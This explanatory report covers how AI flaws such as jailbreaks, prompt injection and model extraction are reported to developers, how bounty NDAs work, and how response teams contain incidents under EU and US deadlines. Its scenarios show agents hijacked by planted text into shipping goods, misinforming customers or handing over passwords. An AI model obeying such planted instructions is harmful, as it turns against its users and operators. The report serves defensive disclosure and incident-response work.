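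Even when a vendor has a reporting channel, it may be unclear whether the channel covers AI flaws. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% lacked a channel. Data science and machine learning platforms did worst, with 68% lacking a channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find these products harder to reach and attack than a public chatbot.

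To see what the 48 policies cover, they divided the relevant text into 422 passages and gave each a code for its subject. Two of them coded the same 100 passages separately, and they measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of passages on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The result was 0.816. If chance would have produced 30% agreement, this would mean the coders agreed on about 87% of passages. One author then coded the rest.

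The largest group, 115 vendors, accepted reports but had not updated their policies to cover AI. They may still act on an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy did not mention AI. But a finder can't know beforehand whether a vendor will act. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd can mislead her, because they have added AI categories to their submission forms. She may be able to select "prompt injection" for a company that has never decided whether to accept such reports.

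Piao and colleagues collected policies up to August 2025, and some large developers have changed their programmes since. The sample also omits the many smaller firms that build on someone else's model. A preliminary look suggested that those firms' policies did not yet address AI flaws, so the 18% is probably too high for the industry as a whole.

### Which flaws companies exclude

The policies that do mention AI treat different flaws very differently. Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors explicitly accepted or excluded each kind:

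| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model's weights or design by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks, for example, represents three of the 11 policies that took a position. Still, it is fairly clear that vendors accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property, and are much less willing to accept reports of flaws in what the model tells people.

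Eight vendors justified exclusions by saying the problem had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said no patch was possible. Google said it rejected jailbreak reports because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be infeasible to fix completely.

Google's point about the session holds when a user gets a chatbot to swear at him, but not when he gets instructions for a weapon, because the eventual victims had no part in the session. If the lack of a complete fix were enough to exclude a flaw, vendors should also exclude prompt injection. Most vendors that mention prompt injection accept reports of it.

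Some vendors accept reports of excluded flaws if the finder can demonstrate harm. This filters out trivial reports, but it gives finders a reason to push the attack further and collect more dangerous material than they need to show that the safeguard failed. Other vendors direct reports of excluded flaws to a separate form or a safety team's email address, and pay nothing for them.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% and misinformation for 15%, but few policies treat either as something to report. The incident records come largely from the news, which covers visible harms more than breaches that a company quietly repaired, so a company can't use the comparison to decide which flaws deserve most attention. The comparison does suggest that the failures the public hears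 about often have no formal reporting route.

### Twelve ways to file a report

For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues examined the reporting forms. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who file reports and people who receive them. They identified five design problems.

Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Those who found a form often couldn't tell what would happen after they submitted it. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine had a route to publication, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations.

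Organisations also disagree about scope and use incompatible categories, so a finder who has classified a flaw for one form may have to classify it again for the next. The forms also vary in length. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Security researchers warned that long forms would discourage people from reporting, while the staff who receive reports wanted more detail. Long forms can still omit important details. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public or about to be, but only CERT/CC and Google collected this.

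The fourth problem was that recipients rarely pass reports on, so a finder who gets tired and stops after one form may leave every other affected company unaware of the flaw.

The last problem is rarer but can put the finder in serious legal trouble. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, possessing the image may be a crime whatever her reason for having it. If she attaches the image to a report as evidence, she may commit another offence and pass illegal material to the recipient. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gave guidance on this.

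### One report from form to recipient

Longpre and colleagues published a sample report that shows how their form works. In the sample, the finder has copied part of the weights of OpenAI models by querying them through the company's API.

She starts by answering three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? The sample answers are yes, yes and no. If she had answered yes to the last question, the software would have stopped the normal submission and directed her to the appropriate authorities.

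She gives an email address, which is optional, and identifies the affected system as GPT-3.5-Turbo. She rates the severity as high and the prevalence as uncommon, and lists developers and organisations as the people affected. Because she has said that an attacker could use the flaw, the form includes extra questions about the attacker, who she says would need only ordinary query access and would be seeking private information. She adds steps for reproducing the result and says she intends to publish within 30 days. The form has six required fields, and someone with more time can complete up to 30.

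In the eighth and last step, the software turns her answers into a file that other organisations' systems can read. She can download the file without FLARE-AI keeping a copy and send it herself, or she can have the software send it. Because she has named an OpenAI model, the software suggests OpenAI as a recipient, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. It can convert the file to the format each recipient uses. The software is designed to give developers the full technical details but incident databases only the public information.

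The sample also contains two entries that its description doesn't support. The finder says that the flaw has caused real-world harm, but the only event she describes is her own test. She lists the affected system as GPT-3.5-Turbo, but writes that she took the weights from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Both mistakes are easy to make. A structured form helps the software send a report to the right company, but someone there still has to read the description to catch such errors.

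Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. These trials are useful evidence about whether people can use the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether it increases the number of reports or helps companies deal with them faster. The tool can save a finder a lot of repeated typing, but a company can still reject a flaw that its policy excludes.

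### Legal risk and the risk of a ban

Even with a good form, a finder may decide that reporting isn't worth the risk. A developer's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", as Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which summarises *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by 34 authors. Read broadly, these bans cover much ordinary testing, and both would probably apply to what the finder in the FLARE-AI sample did.

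They want developers to publish rules for testing and to offer a safe harbour that applies unless there is evidence that the researcher broke them. Some developers already offer something like this. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of those that don't.

A developer that promises not to sue may still suspend the finder's account. To show that a jailbreak is universal, she has to send many harmful requests, as an attacker would. Monitoring staff may ban her before she has enough evidence for a useful report, and she could lose a tool she needs for her other work. A safe harbour for AI research would therefore have to cover suspensions as well as lawsuits, or at least give researchers a quick way to get an account back.

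Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that legal risk also affects companies' behaviour. A report is a written record that the developer knew about a danger, and someone who is later hurt could use it to argue negligence. They note that OpenAI supported a bill in 2026 that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though the company later retreated from that position. Its support for the bill is evidence that it worries about liability, but not that anyone ignored a report because of it. Legal risk also explains why a company might have no reporting channel better than it explains why a company might ignore an email. Once a report has arrived, the record exists, and a court might think worse of a company that never replied.

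### What the bounties offer and what they demand

A bounty can solve part of this problem by giving the finder permission to test and perhaps some money. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, requires a reported behaviour to occur in at least half of attempts.

Requiring a behaviour to occur in at least half of attempts makes reports much easier to check. Five attempts to reproduce a behaviour that occurs half the time will all fail only about 3% of the time, compared with 59% for a behaviour that occurs a tenth of the time. But a finder whose attack succeeds exactly half the time will see fewer than five successes in 38% of ten-attempt tests, so she should run more trials before concluding that it doesn't qualify. The rule can also exclude serious flaws. Planted text that hijacks an agent in 30% of attempts wouldn't qualify, although on a busy page it could harm hundreds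 of people.

OpenAI and Anthropic use private programmes to handle reports of jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe very similar conditions for the two programmes. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants need its express consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. Neither company makes clear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

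Anthropic has much more open terms for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone may submit one without signing an NDA, publish it at a time agreed with the company, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the open programme after the US government reportedly prompted the suspension of Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities.

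That may well be why the programme appeared when it did, but there is also a reasonable case for stricter secrecy about weapons. If a jailbreak reveals a hole in some software, the vendor can patch it, but there is no comparable fix for a leaked pathogen recipe. This is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers private, though it doesn't explain why a researcher shouldn't be allowed to say, a year after the fix, that the jailbreak existed.

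Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid alternative. Bounty programmes generally don't pay less for AI flaws than for ordinary vulnerabilities. Of the 33 programmes for which Piao and colleagues could find public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less.

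But more money won't recruit someone who objects to signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, most commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, were critical. They complained that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One said that the subject suited him very well but that an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many capable people stayed away, but his does suggest that a developer would have to change the NDA requirement to recruit him.

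### Opening the channels without helping attackers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. Researchers would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers private, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed waiting period. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want programmes to run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to test one product, and they want developers to share jailbreak data and repairs regularly. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged such a sharing agreement among its members, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

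In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that would take in reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and pay finders from a fund that developers contribute to. Longpre and Appel propose a similar Disclosure Coordination Center with a wider list of recipients, including data providers, hosting services and the makers of apps built on a model. They also want finders to attach statistics on how often the bad output occurs, which would prevent some arguments about reproducibility.

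Developers have good reason to be cautious, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher and use a safe harbour to work undisturbed. The two proposals address this danger differently. Longpre and Appel want finders to be able to report anonymously, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to verify the identity of everyone who submits a report.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by separating receiving a report from giving permission to test. Accepting an anonymous jailbreak report carries little risk, because even a malicious sender gives the company information it can use to stop him. Permission to send thousands of harmful requests without being banned is far more useful to an attacker, so it makes sense to limit it to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. The danger of impostors doesn't justify closing the ordinary reporting channel. Open channels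 do take staff time, especially now that people can generate plausible reports automatically.

The danger of leaks is harder to deal with. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason why FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports. Its recipients do keep them, though. Suppose every recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

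1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 2% for one recipient and about 18% for ten. The finder has to weigh that against the users of the nine companies she would otherwise leave unprotected. With a universal jailbreak for weapons, it makes sense to tell the affected developers and leave the general databases until later, even if the software offers to notify everyone at once.

A permanent NDA is a poor way to prevent leaks because most of its term falls after the flaw is fixed. But an old jailbreak may still work on a competitor's model, or on open-weight models that nobody can update, which is a reason to keep the exact prompts private for longer. It is also a reason to let the finder warn the competitor, which current agreements may prevent.

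Requiring reporters to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) doesn't prevent leaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks and reject the NDA post them on X. The developer then gets no embargo, and attackers may learn the details before the developer's staff do.

### What has to be in place before a programme opens

The British government advises caution about starting such programmes too soon. Its advice comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In September 2025 they published *From bugs to bypasses*, on adapting software vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards. Their term "safeguard bypass" includes jailbreaks.

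The main condition reported in Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* is that a developer should already have mature security management and disclosure practices, because otherwise its staff may mishandle the bypasses that people send in. The starting point is the NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, which recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that a report reaches someone who can help fix the problem. Piao and colleagues found that more than a third of AI vendors had no such channel.

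Next, the developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders to look for more. Otherwise it may spend its bounty money on problems its own staff could have found quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists two further recommendations: the developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

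An identifier is particularly useful in a report about an AI system. If the finder can copy a reference to the exact conversation, staff may be able to look up the model version and settings that she couldn't see. They then don't have to rely on her description of a model that may have changed since she used it.

The advice draws on the institute's work testing the safeguards of leading models and on its role as a judge in Gray Swan's large public contest to attack AI agents. It is a judgement based on experience, and the two agencies don't claim to have compared companies that followed it with companies that didn't. They broadly welcome bounty programmes, but say that having one doesn't by itself make a model safer and that sorting the reports can take a lot of work. They leave open how much to pay, how public a programme should be, and how to handle an attack that works on several companies'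 models.

A developer that opens a bounty program before it has the staff to run it will receive working jailbreaks faster than it can fix them. The people who report them may keep quiet because they believe someone is working on a fix.

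## What a standing response team does

A response team is a standing group with the staff and authority to test each report, decide how urgent it is and get the system changed. One AI flaw can involve a team at the developer, another at an organisation that uses the system, and an outside coordinator, all with very different powers.

### Developers, customers and coordinators

Many software companies have a product security incident response team, or PSIRT, which handles security flaws in the company's products. At an AI developer, this team can have a classifier changed or a model version withdrawn for every user of a hosted system at once. It can't fix software that customers have built around the model, and it has no say over a competitor's model with the same weakness. It also works for the company whose reputation suffers if the flaw becomes public.

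A bank or hospital may have a computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, which protects that one organisation from attacks of any kind. If an AI agent starts forwarding patients' records to strangers, this team can cut off the agent's email, change its passwords and have staff do the work by hand. The team can't retrain the model, and it may not be able to find out why the model misbehaved.

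A coordinator such as CERT/CC can warn the affected companies and the public, but it doesn't control the model or the hospital's network and can't make anyone act.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that contracts divide the work between developers and customers before an incident. Developers would be responsible for the model, its built-in safeguards and the servers it runs on. Customers would be responsible for the prompts and data they supply, the filters in their own applications, and detecting incidents. If detection is left to customers, though, a widespread attack may go unnoticed. When a planted web page hijacks one agent at each of 200 companies, each company sees a single odd event, and only the developer could notice the pattern.

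The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) includes an invented case in which nobody has settled these questions. A company's planning agent reads planted instructions in an outside report and ships goods from a warehouse in the middle of the night. The developer says the model is working normally. The firm that supplied the agent says the command was unexpected. The warehouse company has too few records to show what happened, so it goes back to planning by hand.

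Which staff a team needs also depends on what went wrong. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, separates attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where both authors work, was planning separate guidance for each. Security engineers can investigate a stolen model, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot encouraged someone's delusions.

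### From acknowledgement to closure

A response team usually acknowledges a report, then reproduces the flaw, ranks it, names a lead, contains the danger, notifies the people affected, repairs the system, verifies the repair and closes the case. In an emergency, several of these steps overlap.

When the team acknowledges a report, the finder learns that a person has it and whom to contact. This is also the best time to ask for any details about the model and the conversation that the report lacks, because the developer may soon update the model or delete the conversation, and the finder may forget the details.

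To reproduce an AI flaw, staff usually have to run the same input many times. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, staff need 29 attempts if it works one time in ten, and 149 if it works one time in fifty. They don't know the success rate when they start, so they have to decide how rare a failure would still matter and run enough attempts to find it. If the system is an agent, they also need a test copy with fake email accounts and fake money, or reproducing the attack could cause the harm they are investigating. The Coalition for Secure AI advises teams to keep the raw outputs, because the model may never produce exactly the same answer again.

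Ranking a report often takes a specialist. An engineer probably can't tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin would work. The length and confidence of an answer are poor guides to its danger, since a single sentence may supply the step an attacker was missing. The coalition's suggested team includes machine learning engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers, business staff and communications specialists. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to add biologists, chemists and clinicians, and limit who else sees the material they are judging.

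A serious case needs one person in charge, whom the coalition calls the incident commander. Under its sample division of roles, an engineer declares an incident or takes a model offline, and the commander is accountable for both decisions. Lawyers give advice before the model goes offline, while communications staff only need to be told. Lawyers are also accountable for what the company tells outsiders. The arrangement is sensible, but it requires a lawyer who can be reached at night. A company should decide in advance whether the commander may go ahead without legal advice, and after how long.

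Containment limits the damage before a lasting repair exists. The coalition suggests different measures for different systems:

| System | Possible containment |
|---|---|
| Chatbot without memory or tools | Filter inputs and outputs more strictly |
| System that remembers past conversations | Reset its memory and isolate the affected sessions |
| System that looks up documents before answering | Quarantine the suspect source and check what the system retrieves |
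| Agent | Turn off tools and tighten its permissions |

A filter won't help much if an agent has already stored the attacker's instructions in its memory. Staff should copy the logs, settings and stored memory before they change anything, because resetting the memory destroys evidence. But if an agent is emptying bank accounts, they should stop it first, even if they lose evidence by doing so.

The team then notifies customers, and any authorities the law requires, while engineers work on the repair. Customers need to know which feature to switch off and which records to check, but they usually don't need to see the text of the attack.

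Verifying a repair, like reproducing an attack, takes many attempts. If the attack fails 300 times in a row after the repair, the staff can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). That figure applies only to the wording they tested. They also have to try variations, preferably with the finder's help, because a filter may block little more than the original phrase.

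Before closing the case, the team tells the finder the outcome and adds her attack to the tests it runs on later versions. The coalition recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolution to find weaknesses in the process, not to assign blame, and giving each improvement a deadline and a named person responsible for it. If a later model fails the same test, the team has to reopen the case.

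### The team at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, started an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that it was fully operational by October. According to the founding announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team's main tasks are to analyse and respond to threats and incidents involving AI, and to lead research on how to handle them. The team covers commercial products but gives most weight to defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

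AISIRT has a group for responding to incidents, tools for finding vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them and a service that tracks current threats. Its staff include system administrators, network engineers, machine learning practitioners and threat researchers. Outside specialists join when a case needs them. The team lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected.

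After a little more than six months, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill said the team had learned that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, that they occur throughout a system and not only in the model, and that existing security processes are mature enough to adapt. They also found that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and that tools for finding AI vulnerabilities weren't ready. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change.

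These are the impressions of two experienced people, not measurements. The claim that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities also follows partly from the team's definition, which covers software holes, weaknesses in machine learning that attackers can exploit, and flaws that allow combined cyber and AI attacks. The lesson is good advice for dealing with an agent that leaks passwords. It is much less useful for a model that gives bad medical advice, because the definition would exclude a chatbot that flatters a sick man into stopping his treatment.

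The team and CERT/CC receive AI reports through the same website that CERT/CC uses for software. The website runs on VINCE, a platform where the coordinator, the finder and the affected companies can work on a case together. By 2026 VINCE could also take in reports from FLARE-AI, the common reporting form. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and companies that build on the affected technology. They can also issue CVE numbers and publish vulnerability notes.

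McIlvenny says that people who find a flaw in one product usually don't check whether others share it. A coordinator's staff can do this checking, which is the strongest reason to involve them. Checking is particularly useful when the flaw is in a widely used tool for connecting models to email or databases, because each affected vendor can then repair its own copy. With a jailbreak, however, the coordinator still depends on each developer to reproduce the attack on its own model and decide that it matters.

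### A procedure from industry and a theory from Japan

The Coalition for Secure AI and the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, have both published guides that extend NIST's standard guidance on responding to computer incidents. The coalition concentrates on procedures, while the institute focuses more on what a team must be able to see and control before any procedure will work.

The coalition wants each team to write playbooks, which are instructions for particular kinds of incident. A playbook explains how to detect the incident, judge its severity, contain it and restore the system, and it includes messages that managers have already approved. Some of the coalition's sample playbooks are in a format that software can run. In its playbook for prompt injection, software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and agents' settings for known attacks. If the software finds an attack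 in a user's message, it suspends the session and alerts a person. It filters web pages that contain attacks and takes agents offline if their settings contain one.

The sample playbook starts with a scan and ends if the scanner finds nothing. But the scanner looks for known attacks, and outside finders are most valuable when they report new ones. A team that uses this playbook therefore also needs to let a person start containment after reading a convincing report, even if the scanner found nothing.

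The Japanese institute argues that developers can't foresee every AI failure, so they should put more effort into detective controls, which limit the damage after a failure. It judges a system by observability, meaning how well staff can follow what the system is doing and why, and controllability, meaning how precisely they can stop or change it. Staff need controllability to act on a problem they see, and if they don't know its cause, they tend to shut down far more than they need to.

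The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone plants instructions in a call centre's list of frequently asked questions, and the chatbot starts telling customers that all returns are free. A team with records of which documents the chatbot consulted can find the altered entry, switch to a safe copy of the list and keep the chatbot running, while a team without them has to suspend the service. The institute gives no measurements of how much time or money such records save.

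Most chatbots keep the same weights between releases, so the institute goes too far in assuming that AI updates itself during operation. But the institute is still right to argue for recording the documents, memory and tools around a model, because these can change every hour.

The guides differ most on automation. The Japanese institute imagines a future system in which an AI infers the cause of an incident, chooses how to contain it and learns from the result. In one scenario, the AI acts before any human steps in. The coalition also recommends using AI to analyse evidence, but suggests isolating the analysis tools because attackers may target them. That caution seems right, because an AI that investigates prompt injection has to read the planted text. If it can also shut down services, an attacker could try to make it shut down the wrong one. Automatic containment is safer when it can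 take only small, reversible actions, such as pausing one session.

### What makes a team standing

A company that has written down all these procedures may still have to improvise when an incident happens. A standing team has people on call, authority to restrict a model, logs that go back far enough to investigate the incident, and practice in responding.

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, plus cover for holidays and illness. Few companies can have a chemist and a lawyer on shift every night. A cheaper arrangement is to have one engineer on duty and a list of specialists who have agreed to answer the phone, much as the first CERT did in 1988.

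The engineer on duty also needs the authority to act. If only a vice-president can turn off an agent's web access, containment is delayed while someone reaches the vice-president and explains the problem. It makes sense to let junior staff take small, reversible steps immediately and to reserve a full shutdown for the commander. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that the controls for stopping a system should sit on a separate, more privileged channel that still works when the system is misbehaving.

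The Coalition for Secure AI lists these items for logs: the user, the time, the prompt, the answer, the model version, the documents retrieved, the tools used and an identifier that links events in the same session. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm act legal, explains that companies have to collect such records before anything goes wrong because the early signs may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. If an attack began 42 days ago and the company deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't investigate the first 12 days. Keeping conversations for longer also creates a risk, since prompts can contain medical or business secrets that could be stolen. One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations on schedule and preserve those connected with an open case.

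The coalition recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an invented incident, along with practical drills that measure how long containment takes. Some exercises should include business managers and practice in notifying regulators. A drill can reveal a mundane problem, such as an expired password for the shutdown controls, that nobody would notice by reading the plan.

Outsiders can see little of how the main AI developers handle incident response. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, which doesn't commit it to reading them at weekends. The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows that OpenAI can pull a model back, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows the same for Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell from either case who could give that order overnight. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to fund their incident processes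 and keep incident records for at least five years. Its commitment on incidents doesn't mention night staff or drills, so a company could meet it with no one on duty at night or at weekends.

### More reports than staff can read

A good team can still fail if it receives more reports than it can check. In 2026 Apple limited how many bug reports a researcher could submit and imposed a 30-day wait, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which cites the Financial Times. Researchers could ask for a higher limit. AI tools had made it easy to produce plausible reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist, and these were clogging Apple's review process.

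The cap also blocked a real report from Bynario, an Italian start-up that had used ChatGPT to find a macOS vulnerability that could give an attacker full control of a computer. Its chief executive, who has an interest in giving a high figure, estimated that the flaw would sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple later contacted Bynario. The trouble with the cap is that it counts submissions regardless of whether the findings are real.

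To illustrate Apple's difficulty, suppose six people can each check five reports a day, and 50 arrive daily. The backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 600 reports after 30 working days. If 2% of those are genuine, 12 real vulnerabilities are waiting to be checked. Hiring four more people would stop the backlog from growing, but it would grow again if the senders' software doubled its output.

A response team can automate some of the checking. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told the Financial Times that bounty programmes had moved from finding vulnerabilities to validating them "at machine speed". Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports describe real flaws, and a filter passes 95% of those and 10% of the rest. Staff would read 117 reports instead of 1,000, of which 19 would be real. But the filter would also reject one real report, which could describe the worst of the 20 flaws. The team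 should therefore read a random sample of the rejected reports and let finders appeal.

Software can partly check a reported jailbreak by submitting the prompt a hundred times and counting how often the model refuses. It is less reliable at judging whether the answers are dangerous, so the most important reports still have to wait for specialists. Legitimate reports of prompt injection contain text meant to hijack an AI, so the software that sorts them shouldn't be able to close a case or send email.

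A company can also use automation to find its own vulnerabilities. Apple uses AI from Anthropic and OpenAI for this, and The Decoder reports that Apple's latest updates contained five times as many fixes as usual. A developer that finds more of its own flaws relies less on outsiders, but it still needs people to check its tools' findings.

### Legal deadlines

Some incidents also start a legal deadline. Four sets of rules matter most to large AI developers:

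| Rules | Status | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, in support of binding rules that the European Commission has had power to enforce since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | 24 hours after the company becomes aware |
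| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred |

The EU code covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, in practice the most capable ones. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Those who follow the code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu also covers cases in which the company only suspects,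 with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a network, including phone apps and operating systems, and requires manufacturers to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The first warning can be short, and *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from Ireland's NCSC, tells companies not to delay it for a deep technical analysis. A fuller notice is due 72 hours after the company becomes aware of the problem. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. An AI agent that people install on their computers fits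 the Irish agency's description of a product. A model that people reach only through a website is a harder case, and its developer would need legal advice.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these incidents include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The deadline runs from the incident according to the Assembly's analysis, but from its discovery according to the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters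 (2025), but starting in 2027 the state will publish a report on the incidents.

New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A company has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The report is brief and, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model.

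What starts a deadline matters as much as the number of hours allowed. A company that is slow to investigate may take longer to "determine" that an incident has occurred, which delays New York's deadline. The EU code's deadline is harder to delay this way because reasonable suspicion is enough to start it, and because companies that follow the code must look for incidents in news reports, social media and public databases.

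### A Friday evening

Suppose a developer sells an agent that people install on their computers, in Europe and elsewhere. The developer has a standing response team and follows the EU code. At 18:00 on Friday 8 January 2027, a researcher reports that text on a web page can make the agent hand over passwords, and includes evidence that criminals are already exploiting this flaw.

| Time | What the team does or learns | Deadlines that follow |
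|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:20 | The engineer on duty acknowledges the report and preserves the related logs | |
| 19:30 | The text hijacks a test copy of the agent in 9 of 20 attempts | |
| 20:00 | The logs contain the same text in 40 customers' sessions, so the commander declares an incident | Cyber Resilience Act: warning by Saturday 20:00, fuller notice by Monday 20:00. EU code: report on a cybersecurity breach by Wednesday |
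| 20:30 | After a call to the lawyer, the engineer turns off the agent's web access | |
| 22:00 | The lawyer sends the EU warning, and customers receive advice to change their passwords | |
| Saturday 10:00 | A European electricity company says a hijacked agent wrecked part of its control system on Friday afternoon | EU code: report on critical infrastructure by Monday 10:00 |
| Sunday 14:00 | The electricity company says the power cut injured two people | California: report by 25 January, if this is a critical safety incident |
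| Sunday 16:00 | The lawyers decide that it is one | New York: report by Wednesday 16:00 |

The lawyers must make two difficult judgements over the weekend. The first is whether the disruption is irreversible, because the two-day deadline applies only if it is, and the electricity company may not know yet whether it can restore the system. The second is whether an agent that obeyed a criminal was out of its developer's control within the meaning of the American laws. In both cases, an early report that proves unnecessary does their company less harm than a missed deadline. If Sunday's news also meant that more people were in imminent danger, California's 24-hour rule would require the company to tell a suitable authority by 14:00 on Monday.

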